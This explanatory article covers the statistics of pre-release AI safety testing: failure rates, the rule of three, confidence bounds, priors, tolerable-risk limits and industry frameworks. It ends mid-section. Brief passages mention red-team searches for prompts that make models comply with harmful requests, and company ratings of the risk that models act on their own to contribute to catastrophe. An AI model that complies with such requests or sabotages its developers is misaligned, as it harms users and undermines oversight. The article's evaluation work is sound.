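# Statistical power and testing budgets in deciding whether an AI model is safe to release

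## What a safety test can tell a release decision

Before a company releases a language model, it tests the model for unwanted behaviour, such as helping with a weapon or falsely claiming to have run a web search. The company gives the model a batch of prompts, and a person, a program or another language model grades each reply. The company then has to infer from these staged exchanges how the model will behave in the far larger number of conversations that follow release.

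Engineers have long had the same problem with the protection system of a nuclear power plant, which does nothing until there is an emergency. They rate such a system by its probability of failure on demand. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) applies this measure to language models. The equivalent here is the failure rate, which is the probability that one use of the model, picked at random from a stated population of uses, produces the harmful behaviour being tested for.

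### Why a behaviour has a rate

A language model writes its reply one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software picks one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how often the software picks less likely tokens, and at temperature zero it always picks the most likely one. Even then, the same prompt can produce different replies. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces this mainly to server load. The number of requests a server processes together affects the order in which it adds numbers, and the rounding errors change with the order.

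Whether a model refuses a given request often has no yes-or-no answer, because the response can change from one try to the next. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) gave four small open models 876 harmful prompts, twenty times each, at various temperatures. For 18% to 28% of the prompts, depending on the model, the verdict changed at least once between refusal, partial help and full compliance. A test that tried each prompt once would have missed all of these changes, though some came from the grader rather than the model, and larger models may be steadier.

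Persistence matters even more when failures are rare. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) drew 10,000 replies to each of 313 harmful requests. Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully when it gave only its most likely reply, but 74.0% of the requests got at least one harmful reply over 10,000 random draws. For Qwen2.5-7B, the rate rose from 1.6% to 63.9%, so a test of only the most likely reply would have shown no difference between the two models.

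Chance therefore enters twice, once in which input arrives and once in which answer the model gives to it. If π(x) is the share of uses in which prompt x arrives, and q(x) is the probability that the model fails on x, the failure rate is

p = Σ π(x) q(x),

with the sum running over all prompts. Reliability engineers call π the operational profile. It belongs to the users and not to the model, which is why the same model can have one failure rate among schoolchildren and another among chemists, and why a failure rate means little until someone states the population.

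Two models with the same failure rate, p, can differ in how likely a test is to catch a failure. Suppose one model always fails on one prompt in a thousand and never on the rest, while another has a one-in-a-thousand chance of failing each time it answers any prompt. Both have a failure rate of 0.1%. A tester who tries 100 random prompts ten times each, for 1,000 replies per model, has about a 10% chance of seeing the first model fail and a 63% chance of seeing the second fail.

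NIST's *New Report*, from the US standards agency, distinguishes a model's accuracy on a fixed set of test questions from its accuracy across all similar questions, and warns that the two may differ and need different calculations. For a release decision, accuracy across all similar questions is nearly always what matters, because few users will enter the exact questions in the test.

### A coin that may be loaded

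Take a coin that someone may have tampered with. Tails stands for a failure, and nobody knows how often it comes up.

Each toss is a trial, one independent unit of testing. With a language model, a trial might be a single prompt, a whole run of a model that uses tools, or an entire campaign by a team of attackers. Suppose that 300 tosses bring no tails. Even after this clean result, the coin may sometimes land tails. A coin with a tails rate of 1% would produce no tails in 300 tosses about 5% of the time, because 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05. A coin with a higher rate would do so less often. The upper bound on the tails rate, the largest rate still compatible with the result at 95% confidence, is therefore about 1%.

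Confidence here describes the method. Someone who sets bounds this way for many coins will set one below the true rate at most one time in twenty. This does not mean there is a 95% chance that this particular coin's true rate is under 1%. Calculating that probability requires starting with an opinion about how common loaded coins are.

If three of the 300 tosses come up tails instead, the natural estimate of the rate is 1%. The standard error measures how far such an estimate typically lies from the true rate by chance. For pass-or-fail results, *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives it as √(s(1−s)/n), where s is the observed share and n is the number of independent trials. Here it is about 0.6 percentage points. For a clean result, with no tails, the formula gives zero, which would wrongly imply that the rate is known exactly, so a clean result needs an upper bound instead.

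Statistical power is the probability that a test detects a failure rate, or a difference between two models, of a given size if it exists. A test with 300 independent trials has a 95% chance of finding at least one failure if the model's failure rate is 1%, but only a 26% chance if the rate is 0.1%. Finding no failures in those trials is therefore decent evidence against a 1% failure rate and hardly any against a 0.1% rate. This is why "we tested it and found nothing" is uninformative without knowing how many trials there were and what they could have found.

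### Two ways to be wrong

A developer can release a model that it should have held back, or hold back a model that it should have released. Both errors depend on the tolerable rate, the highest failure rate at which the developer or a regulator would still allow release. (How anyone picks that number is a separate matter, and not a purely statistical one.)

Suppose the tolerable failure rate is 1% and a model is released only if it completes 300 trials without a failure. A model just above the limit has about a 5% chance of passing, which would be a false certification. This strict rule also rejects many acceptable models. A model with a failure rate of 0.5%, half the limit, fails the test 78% of the time, and a model at 0.1%, a tenth of the limit, fails it 26% of the time.

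The developer could relax the rule to allow one failure in the 300 trials. The model with a 0.1% failure rate would then fail the test only 4% of the time, but a model at the 1% limit would now pass 20% of the time. With the number of trials fixed, a looser rule always blocks fewer safe models but passes more unsafe ones. Reducing both errors takes more trials or better ones.

Statistical calculations do not determine whether an unnecessary delay or a false certification is worse. An unnecessary delay loses the developer money and deprives users of a useful product, while a false certification may hurt people who never agreed to the risk. A failure rate also doesn't measure how severe the failures are. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues point out that a reliable system can be unsafe if its rare failures are catastrophic, and an unreliable one can be safe if its frequent failures are harmless.

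### Three questions that need different statistics

People who ask whether a model is safe enough may want to know whether its failure rate is below a limit, whether it is safer than the model it replaces, or whether it can do some dangerous thing at all. A good answer to one of these questions can be a bad answer to another.

To show that a failure rate is below a limit, a developer needs trials that resemble real use and an upper bound on the rate that falls below the limit. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, came close to such trials at OpenAI. They took past ChatGPT conversations, removed the old model's reply, had the new model write another, and counted the failures. They also measured the rates after release, and for GPT-5.4 they found 3.7 failures concerning self-harm per 100,000 replies, 39.0 concerning hate,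 and 110.2 concerning sexual content. These rates cover one slice of ChatGPT traffic and depend on an automated grader's judgments, but they give a rough idea of how rare such failures are.

Comparing a new model with the old one requires an estimate of the difference between them and its standard error. Miller recommends giving both models the same questions and analysing the difference question by question. Questions that are hard for one model tend to be hard for the other, so part of the noise cancels. A test can correctly identify the worse model even when it underestimates both rates. For hateful content, the simulation by Williams and colleagues predicted a rise from 14.3 to 25.1 per 100,000 between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, and the real rates rose from 17.8 to 39.0. A developer who relied on the simulation to enforce a limit of 30 per 100,000 would have released a model that broke it.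 A new model that improves on the old one may also still exceed the limit if the old one did.

One success is enough to show that a model can do a dangerous thing. No number of failed attempts proves that it can't; they only bound how often that kind of attempt works, and a more skilful attacker may do better. When testing whether a model has a dangerous capability at all, it therefore makes sense to abandon realistic prompts and use red teams, which are people or programs that search for inputs that make a model misbehave. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) explain in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* that this search shifts the prompts towards those that work. It reveals where and how a model fails, but not how probable failure is in a population of prompts fixed beforehand.

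OpenAI's own figures show that hard test prompts can greatly overstate how often a model fails in real traffic and can also miss an increase in failures. The company keeps a set of prompts that made earlier models misbehave. GPT-5.4 failed on 5.7% of those about hate, roughly 150 times its failure rate in real traffic. Neither GPT-5.2 nor GPT-5.4 failed on any of the prompts about extremism, yet the failure rate in real traffic rose from 0.8 per 100,000 with GPT-5.2 to 4.6 per 100,000 with GPT-5.4.

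### Thousands of tests, millions of uses

Anthropic's *Forecasting rare language model behaviors* points out that a developer might test a model on thousands of examples, while a released model may process billions of queries a day. ChatGPT alone has reached 1.2 billion active users, according to an OpenAI product lead cited in the Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Search Volume Is Now About 20% Of Google's* (2026).

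The effect of that gap is easy to calculate. If each use fails with probability p, it goes well with probability 1 − p. If the uses are independent, all N of them go well with probability (1 − p)ᴺ. The probability of at least one failure in N uses is what remains:

1 − (1 − p)ᴺ.

The expected number of failures is Np. Here are both figures for a million uses, along with the chance that a test of 1,000 trials shows any failure.

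| Failure rate | Chance that 1,000 trials show a failure | Chance of a failure in 1,000,000 uses | Expected failures in 1,000,000 uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 63% | almost 100% | 1,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10% | almost 100% | 100 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1% | almost 100% | 10 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.1% | 63% | 1 |
| 1 in 10,000,000 | 0.01% | 10% | 0.1 |

A model that fails at a rate of 1 in 100,000 uses will almost certainly show no failures in a thousand test trials, but will almost certainly fail at least once in a million uses.

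In the row for one in a million, the expected number of failures is one, but the chance of at least one failure is about 63%. There is a 37% chance of none, a 37% chance of exactly one, and a 26% chance of two or more. For this same case, with a million queries (N) and a failure rate of one in a million (p), Angell and colleagues approximate the probability of at least one failure as Np = 1. That approximation is accurate only when Np is far below one.

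The formula also assumes that uses are independent and that p stays constant. This may be reasonable for separate chats that each start afresh. It is less reasonable when a working attack spreads through an online forum and failures cluster, or when a model carries memory from one task to the next.

Larger tests can detect rarer misbehaviour, but they still miss the rarest kinds. With some 700,000 sampled replies, Williams and colleagues calculated that they could count on noticing a new kind of misbehaviour only if it occurred in at least about 1 in 35,000 replies, partly because they assumed their audit needed ten instances to be sure of spotting it. For kinds of misbehaviour already on the list, OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) puts the lowest detectable rate at about 1 in 200,000 messages. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with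 Proper Evaluation* (2026) calls plain sampling computationally infeasible for probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. This is right for everyone near 1 in a billion and for most testers near 1 in 100,000, but at the latter rate it seems too pessimistic for a company that can pay for hundreds of thousands of samples.

Most developers have much smaller testing budgets. Suppose one is about to release an assistant and expects a million conversations in the first month in which the harmful behaviour could come up. It has the budget for 30,000 tests. It could design them to resemble those conversations, repeat them on the assistant's predecessor, or give them to a red team, but a test used in one way isn't available for the others. The developer also hasn't yet decided how many failures it would accept in that first month.

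## Setting the failure rate that can be tolerated

Before it sees any test results, the assistant's developer should decide how many failures it would accept, because afterwards it is too easy to find reasons why the results are good enough. Zero isn't realistic, so the developer has to say how small a failure rate is acceptable. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), accepts that nobody can reduce AI's risks to exactly zero, though he thinks the right choices can make them "very small".

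### From a judgement about harm to a rate

The simplest method is to divide the number of failures the developer can accept by the number of uses it expects. If this developer would tolerate ten serious failures in the first month's million conversations, the tolerable rate is 1 in 100,000.

The ten has to come from somewhere. Many failures hurt nobody, because the user ignores the bad reply or spots the mistake. If the developer would accept H cases of actual harm, expects N uses, and thinks that a failure leads to harm with probability h, the tolerable rate is

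p = H / (N × h).

If the tolerated rate of harm is one case in a million conversations, and the probability h that a failure leads to harm is one in ten, the model can fail in at most 1 in 100,000 conversations. If half of all failures lead to harm, the limit drops to 1 in 500,000. The value of h is often the least certain part of the calculation, since a test records what the model writes and not what the user does next.

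At a rate of 1 in 100,000, the month's total would exceed ten failures by chance about 42% of the time. To be 95% sure of no more than ten, the developer would need a rate of about 0.6 in 100,000. This developer will tolerate an average of ten failures a month, so it keeps the limit of 1 in 100,000. It will have to revisit that limit if the assistant becomes popular, because five million conversations a month at the same rate would produce an average of fifty failures.

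Failures of different severity need separate limits. With a single limit for all of them, a drop in rude replies could offset a rise in dangerous ones.

For catastrophes, it makes more sense to limit the chance that even one happens over the whole deployment than to rely on an average. If each of N independent uses has probability p of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one is 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ. To keep that chance at or below a small value c, p can be at most about c/N. If the developer accepts a 1% chance of a catastrophe in a year when the assistant holds 12 million conversations, the tolerable rate is about 8 in 10 billion conversations, which is about 12,000 times stricter than the limit for serious failures.

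Even a 1% annual chance of catastrophe may be too high. If ten developers each have an independent 1% chance of causing one in a given year, the chance of at least one catastrophe is nearly 10%. If a developer has to divide its 1% among five kinds of catastrophe, the failure rate it can tolerate for each kind is less than 2 in 10 billion.

### Which claim needs proof

A statistical test begins with a claim, the null hypothesis, and rejects it only if the results would be improbable if the claim were true. The usual cut-off is a probability of 5%. With little data, the test seldom rejects the null hypothesis, so the choice of null hypothesis largely determines whether a model that has had little testing is released.

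Suppose a model is presumed unsafe, with a failure rate of at least 1%, until testing refutes this. A model that fails 1% of the time would get through fifty trials without a failure 61% of the time, so fifty clean trials don't refute the presumption and the developer can't release the model. Under this rule, a sample that is too small prevents the release of safe models as well as unsafe ones.

Now suppose the starting claim is that the new model is no worse than the old one, and the developer holds it back only if the tests refute that. Small samples then make release more likely, which gives a developer in a hurry a reason to test less. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) calculates how often a comparison would detect the difference between failure rates of 1% and 0.5%. With the 520 prompts of AdvBench, a widely used public set of harmful requests, it would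 do so only 22.6% of the time. A developer whose new model failed twice as often as the old one would therefore have about a three-in-four chance of finding "no significant increase". With the 400 prompts of HarmBench, another public set, the chance would be higher.

### Small declines that add up

Medical researchers have the same problem when they compare a new drug with one that already works, and they use a non-inferiority test. Before the trial, they choose a margin, the largest loss of benefit they would accept in exchange for the new drug's other advantages, such as fewer side effects. They start from the claim that the new drug is worse by at least that margin, and they need evidence from the trial to reject it.

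For a language model, the developer would have to show that the new model's failure rate exceeds the old one's by less than the margin. This requires the upper bound on the difference to fall below the margin. A small sample gives a high upper bound, which makes the requirement harder to meet, so the burden of proof is back on the developer.

The margin should depend on how far the old model's failure rate is below the tolerable rate. If the old model fails 0.5 times in 100,000 uses and the limit is 1, a margin of 0.1 allows five increases of that size before the rate reaches the limit. A margin of 1 would be useless, since it could admit a model with a rate of nearly 1.5, well above the limit.

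Even a small margin can add up to a large increase in the failure rate if the developer compares each new model with the previous one. Suppose each release may fail up to 10% more often than the one before. The failure rate could more than double after eight releases and more than triple after twelve, even though every model passed its test. Medical statisticians call this biocreep. A developer can prevent it by comparing every new model with a fixed reference, or by enforcing an absolute limit alongside the comparison.

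### Putting a price on each mistake

The 5% cut-off is a convention and is not based on the consequences of a mistake. Kaur sets out a rule from Bayesian decision theory that takes them into account.

The rule compares two hypotheses. Under "elevated risk" the model fails at some rate p, and under "acceptable risk" it fails at a lower rate, which is half of p in Kaur's worked figures. Before testing, someone states the prior odds, which are the probability of elevated risk divided by the probability of acceptable risk. Multiplying these odds by the test result's likelihood ratio gives the posterior odds. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the result under elevated risk divided by its probability under acceptable risk. A clean result has a likelihood ratio below one, so it lowers the odds of elevated risk.

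Let L be the cost of releasing an unsafe model divided by the cost of needlessly delaying a safe one. Releasing is the better bet if the probability of elevated risk, multiplied by the cost of a bad release, is no greater than the probability of acceptable risk multiplied by the cost of a delay. Rearranging gives

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio ≤ 1/L,

so the developer may release only if

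likelihood ratio ≤ 1/(L × prior odds).

A regulator who considers a bad release 100 times as harmful as a needless delay, and who starts from even odds, needs a likelihood ratio of at most 0.01, which leaves about a 1% probability of elevated risk. If p is 1%, each clean trial multiplies the odds by 0.99/0.995, or about 0.995, so it takes 915 clean trials in a row to bring them down to 0.01. Kaur gives this figure and those for lower rates. The table also shows what the same regulator would need from other starting odds.

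| Prior odds of elevated risk | Highest allowed likelihood ratio | Clean trials needed if p = 1% | If p = 0.1% | If p = 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 to 1 | 0.001 | 1,372 | 13,806 | 138,145 |
| 1 to 1 | 0.01 | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 |
| 1 to 10 | 0.1 | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 |
| 1 to 100 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The last row shows a weakness of the rule. Anyone who is already 99% sure that the model is safe needs no tests, and the developer is the party most likely to be that sure before testing.

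Agreeing on which failure rate, p, counts as dangerous is more important than agreeing on the exact loss, L, from a bad release. Making L ten times larger adds only about 458 trials when p is 1%, because each clean trial shrinks the odds by the same factor, while making p ten times smaller requires ten times as many trials.

For the assistant, p is 1 in 100,000. If all 30,000 tests found no failures, the likelihood ratio would be 0.86, and someone who started from even odds would still assign a 46% probability to elevated risk. The rule would then allow release only if L were below about 1.2, which would mean that releasing an unsafe model was hardly worse than delaying a safe one.

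The formula doesn't specify who chooses L and the prior odds. A developer that counts only its own losses will set a lower L than a regulator that counts everyone's. Developers do sometimes delay releases despite the cost. Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that Anthropic has paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety measures can keep up.

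A regulator could fix both numbers, or could avoid relying on any single prior. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues say that choosing one prior is often controversial, so they repeat their calculation over a set of priors and report the range of answers. A cautious regulator could likewise consider several priors and allow release only if the rule holds for the most pessimistic prior and the highest L that anyone can reasonably defend.

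The rule is harder to apply to losses that have no agreed value. If the loss from a catastrophe is unlimited, the rule forbids every release, because it requires a likelihood ratio of zero, which no number of clean trials can achieve. Any finite L implicitly puts a value on lives. The rule also assigns the same loss to all unsafe models, though one that fails at 100 times the limit would do far more damage than one just above it. For catastrophes, it seems better to set a hard limit on the probability, such as the 1% chance per year above. That is still a value judgement, but people can debate it without first agreeing on how large a loss to assign to a catastrophe.

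### Numbers and words in current frameworks

Leading companies and regulators tend to put numbers on how bad a harm would be or what a model can do, but describe the probability of harm they will accept in words. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (April 2025) defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework (September 2025) defines critical capability levels, at which a model without extra protection could cause severe harm, and requires a judgement that the remaining risk is acceptable.

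Anthropic set a much lower bar for severity in a draft bill that Politico obtained. The threshold is over $1 billion in damage, or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026). To derive a tolerable failure rate from such a threshold, a developer would also need to know the highest acceptable probability of an event that severe.

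Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July, uses numbers to define some of its triggers for stronger protection, such as a model that can replace the company's entire research staff at no more than five times the cost, or a doubling of the pace of AI progress. It describes the risk itself in words, recommending that developers make "a strong argument", for instance that small groups will not become "significantly more likely" to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the company's own risk assessment is adequate.

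They need the approval of the board and of the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, if the case depends heavily on marginal risk, the argument that other companies' models pose much of the danger anyway. This argument resembles the "no worse than before" test, but it compares the new model with competitors' models instead of the old one. It can drift in the same way, because if every company measures itself against the others, all of them can become more dangerous together. Anthropic partly addresses this by promising to acknowledge when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms, even if its marginal contribution is small.

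The EU's Code of Practice offers companies a voluntary way to comply with the AI Act. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* requires companies that sign to define measurable risk tiers, add an "appropriate" safety margin and go ahead only if they find the risk acceptable. They may state their risk estimates as probabilities or in words such as "moderate" or "critical". They must also give independent evaluators free access to a model after release, unless it counts as "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model.

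Verbal ratings can show that a risk is rising, but they make it hard to tell how fast. In October 2025, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in Anthropic's *Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, rated the risk that the company's models would act on their own in ways that contribute to a catastrophe as "very low, but not fully negligible". Anthropic used almost the same words for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. In April, Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) rated the risk for Claude Mythos Preview as very low but higher than before. By August the rating was "low", according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Without knowing what probability each phrase stands for, readers can't tell whether the risk doubled over those ten months or grew a hundredfold.

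Outsiders can still challenge the reasoning behind a verbal rating. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, concluded in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its "very low" rating for the risk from AI that automates research.

One good reason for companies to avoid setting numbers is that they may be unable to measure them. An early version of Anthropic's policy required a sixfold buffer so that tests would give warning while a model was still well short of a dangerous ability. Anthropic (2026) acknowledges in the policy's published history that its tests in one area were not designed to establish this buffer, and that it could not confidently predict the buffer with its techniques. The company relied on observation and rough predictions instead.

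### Limits for aircraft and reactors

Aviation regulators in Europe and the United States require that any single system failure that would destroy a large airliner have an average probability of no more than about one in a billion per flight hour. The European regulator, EASA, explains the figure in its guidance. Historically, there was about one serious accident per million flight hours, and aircraft systems caused about a tenth of them. New designs should do no worse, which allows one serious accident caused by aircraft systems per ten million hours. The regulators then assumed, admittedly arbitrarily, that an aircraft has about a hundred possible catastrophic failures, and divided the allowance equally among them.

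The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission also started from risks that people already face. Under its 1986 safety goals, a reactor should add no more than 0.1% to a nearby resident's risk of dying in an accident. One benchmark it uses in practice is that a reactor's core should be damaged no more than once in 10,000 years of operation, or about once a century across a hundred reactors. These are goals, not strict legal limits, but they show that a regulator can choose a number without putting a price on a disaster.

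The assistant's limit of 1 in 100,000 looks strict by industrial standards, but it permits far more failures than the same rate would in a safety system that is rarely used. IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems, has four levels of reliability. For systems that act only when called upon, the strictest level covers failure probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10,000 per demand. Such a system may face one demand a year, while the assistant will face a million a month.

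Engineers verify the aviation limit by combining the known failure rates of individual parts, and they add backups so that no single fault is fatal. They don't test it by flying a billion hours, which would take one aircraft about 114,000 years. For software, engineers have no accepted way to calculate how likely a programming error is, so regulators instead require a more rigorous development process where an error would be more dangerous. A language model also has no list of parts with known failure rates, so its developer depends far more on testing the whole system.

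## Calculating how many tests are needed

The assistant's developer will tolerate one failure in 100,000 conversations and has the budget for 30,000 tests. Even if the assistant passes all of them, the developer won't have shown that it meets the limit. Showing that would take about 300,000 tests without a failure.

### Clean results and the rule of three

A model with failure rate p gets through n independent trials without a failure with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. To have at most a 5% chance of passing a model that fails at the tolerable rate, a developer needs enough trials to satisfy

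(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05.

Taking logarithms and dividing by ln(1 − p), which is negative and so reverses the inequality, gives

n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p).

The top of the fraction is about −3, and for small p the bottom is very close to −p, so n ≈ 3/p. Turned round, n clean trials put the upper bound on the failure rate at about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. Hanley and Lippman-Hand explained it to doctors in a 1983 article, *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?*

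| Tolerable rate | Clean tests needed (exact) | Rule of three |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 300 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 3,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 30,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 299,572 | 300,000 |

Medicine has used the rule of three for decades. Eypasch and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, urged surgeons to remember it whenever someone reports a complication rate of zero, and said it holds for more than 30 patients. With only ten patients, the rule gives an upper bound of 30%, while the exact bound is 26%. Drug companies apply the rule to side effects that never appeared in their trials. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* warns that this can make an unseen side effect look more common than it is, because a small trial gives a high bound even if the drug is safe.

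The 3 in the rule of three applies to 95% confidence. For 90% it becomes 2.3, and for 99% it becomes 4.6. Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*, used the exact formula at 90% confidence to plan a small trial. Up to 31% of patients on the cancer drug cisplatin have permanent hearing loss. If seven patients take an added protective treatment and none loses hearing, the researchers can conclude with 90% confidence that the rate with the treatment is below 31%.

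If the assistant passed 30,000 tests without a failure, the upper bound on its failure rate would be just under 1 in 10,000, or about 100 failures in the first month. The developer wanted at most ten. The same result is also compatible with no failures, so the bound isn't a forecast. But an assistant that failed exactly as often as the limit allows would pass all 30,000 tests 74% of the time, and one that failed three times as often would still pass them all 41% of the time.

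Showing that a model meets the catastrophe limit of 8 in 10 billion would take about 3.6 billion clean tests, or 120,000 times the budget. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) gives a similar figure for ordinary software, three billion runs for a limit of one failure in a billion. It suggests proving mathematically that the program handles most inputs correctly and sampling only the rest. If the unproved inputs make up 1% of uses, the number of runs falls a hundredfold, to about 30 million. The method suits ordinary programs better than an assistant, because it needs an exact definition of failure and, for an assistant, proofs that cover whole classes of conversations.

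### When some tests fail

The usual way to calculate an upper bound with some failures is the Clopper–Pearson method, which dates from 1934. If k of the n trials fail, the upper bound U is the failure rate at which k or fewer failures would have a probability of exactly 5%:

Σ C(n, i) Uⁱ (1 − U)ⁿ⁻ⁱ = 0.05, summing from i = 0 to k.

Here C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose which i trials fail. With no failures, only the first term remains, so (1 − U)ⁿ = 0.05 and U = 1 − 0.05^(1/n). This is the exact form of the rule of three. For larger k, a statistics program finds U by trial and error.

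A developer can use the same equation to plan testing that allows some failures. Allowing one failure raises the number of tests needed from 3.00/p to about 4.74/p, and allowing two raises it to about 6.30/p. For the assistant, that means about 474,000 tests with one allowed failure, or about 630,000 with two.

If a test set is only just large enough to certify a model with no failures, a single failure prevents certification. *Learning to Read Events for Exact State Tracking with Frozen Language Models* (2026) tested whether a model could read about 43,700 events in a long input without a mistake. If the model read 299 such inputs flawlessly, the lower bound on its success rate would be 99.003%, just enough to certify 99%. One flawed input among the 299 would reduce the bound to 98.4%. Certifying 99% with one failure would take 473 inputs in total.

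The developer has to choose the number of allowed failures before testing. If it plans a test that allows no failures, sees one, and then extends the test to the size that allows one, it gets two chances to pass, and a model whose failure rate is exactly at the limit will pass 7.6% of the time instead of 5%.

*Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) applies the method to the probability that a model's output is harmful, and notes two awkward features. The lower bound stays at zero until a harmful output appears, so a test that finds none can never show that a model is unsafe. The bounds also change abruptly as samples accumulate. For example, an upper bound falls steadily while no harmful outputs appear, then jumps at the first one.

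Ordinary 95% confidence intervals would do worse. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, simulated thousands of small evaluations with known success rates. With 100 questions, the intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time.

Bowyer and colleagues recommend Wilson or Bayesian intervals instead, because Clopper–Pearson intervals are usually wider than they need to be. This advice is better suited to reporting a benchmark score than to enforcing a limit on rare failures. After n tests with no failures, the one-sided 95% Wilson upper bound on the failure rate is about 2.7/n. A model with a failure rate just above that would pass all n tests 6.7% of the time, so the bound would be too low more often than the stated 5%. The bound used in a release test should be too low at most 5% of the time whatever the true failure rate is, and the Clopper–Pearson bound meets that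 requirement.

### How much prior evidence counts

The developer has evidence about the assistant besides its test results. For example, the developer may have watched the previous model in use for a year. A Bayesian calculation can include this evidence through a prior, which describes how probable each failure rate seemed before the tests.

For failure rates, statisticians often use a beta distribution, written Beta(a, b). Its mean is a/(a + b), and using it is roughly equivalent to having seen a failures in a + b earlier trials. After k failures in n new trials, it becomes Beta(a + k, b + n − k). The 95% limit is then the value that the failure rate has a 95% probability of being below.

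The prior can determine the estimated risk when a test produces no failures, whereas many failures soon outweigh any reasonable prior. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002) showed this in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, using an example from Hanley and Lippman-Hand. An old dye for medical scans causes a serious reaction in 0.15% of patients, and a new one has caused none in 167. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 1.8% for the new dye's risk. Winkler and colleagues instead started from a prior with a mean of 0.15% and a 95% chance that the risk was below 0.75%. With the same data, their upper bound was 0.11%, about a sixteenth of the rule-of-three figure.

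A prior meant to express no opinion doesn't avoid the problem, because statisticians disagree about which prior does that. Here are the 95% limits for the assistant under four priors. The first two are common choices for expressing no opinion, and the last two express confidence that failures are rare.

| Prior | Limit before testing, per 100,000 | Limit after 30,000 clean tests, per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
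| Beta(1, 1) | 95,000 | 10.0 |
| Beta(0.5, 0.5) | 99,400 | 6.4 |
| Beta(1, 200,000) | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| Beta(1, 300,000) | just under 1 | 0.9 |

With the last prior, the assistant meets its limit of 1 in 100,000 before any testing. A Beta(1, b) prior must be equivalent to about 270,000 clean tests to bring the assistant under the limit after 30,000 actual clean tests. A developer could perhaps justify such a prior with several hundred thousand carefully checked conversations from the previous model, but only if the new model behaves much like the old one. OpenAI's failure rate for hateful content more than doubled between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, so a prior based on the older model would have been badly misleading. A developer that uses a prior should therefore publish the upper bound on the failure rate implied by the prior alone, as well as the bound after testing.

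Winkler and colleagues make a good case against relying on upper bounds alone. The newborn daughter of one of them was the first baby to test positive in a screening programme, after about 13,000 correct negatives. They calculated a 5.3% chance that she had the disorder using their best estimate of the test's false-positive rate, but the more cautious rule-of-three bound on that rate made the disorder look less likely, at 1.8%.

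*Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* points out that adding several rule-of-three bounds together makes the combined estimate more pessimistic. Suppose the developer checks each of its 30,000 test conversations for five kinds of failure and finds none. Adding the five separate bounds gives a total of about 50 per 100,000. If the developer instead counts any of the five as a failure, the same data give a bound of 10 per 100,000 for all five together, still with 95% confidence.

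### The cost of rejecting good models

A test that allows some failures takes longer but rejects fewer good models. Suppose the limit is a failure rate of 1 in 10,000. The rules below all pass a model at that limit about 5% of the time, but they differ in how often they reject a good model.

| Failures allowed | Tests needed | Rejects a model at half the limit | Rejects a model at a tenth of the limit |
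|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29,956 | 78% | 26% |
| 1 | 47,440 | 69% | 8% |
| 2 | 62,960 | 61% | 3% |
| 10 | 169,600 | 23% | almost 0% |

For a developer that expects its model to be about ten times better than the limit, allowing one failure seems worthwhile. It requires 58% more tests than allowing none, but cuts the chance of needlessly rejecting the model from 26% to 8%. These percentages are almost the same for any small limit, because they depend on the expected number of failures, np. With the assistant's limit of 1 in 100,000, each rule needs ten times as many tests.

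Passing a model takes many more tests when its failure rate is only slightly below the limit. If the limit is p, a developer needs about 19/p tests for an 80% chance of passing a model that fails at half the limit, and roughly 600/p for one at 90% of the limit. *CORE-RL* (2026) describes the same steep rise in tests of automated control policies. In one of its simulated environments, 45 runs without a failure are enough to show with 90% confidence that a policy fails at most 5% of the time, but the number of runs required grows rapidly as the observed failure rate approaches 5%. Building a model with some safety margin may therefore cost less than proving that a borderline one is acceptable.

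### Comparing two models

A developer that wants to know whether a new model fails less often than the old one has to estimate two rates, and each estimate has its own error. If it gives n different prompts to each model, the standard error of the difference between the observed rates is

√([p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / n),

where p₁ and p₂ are the two failure rates.

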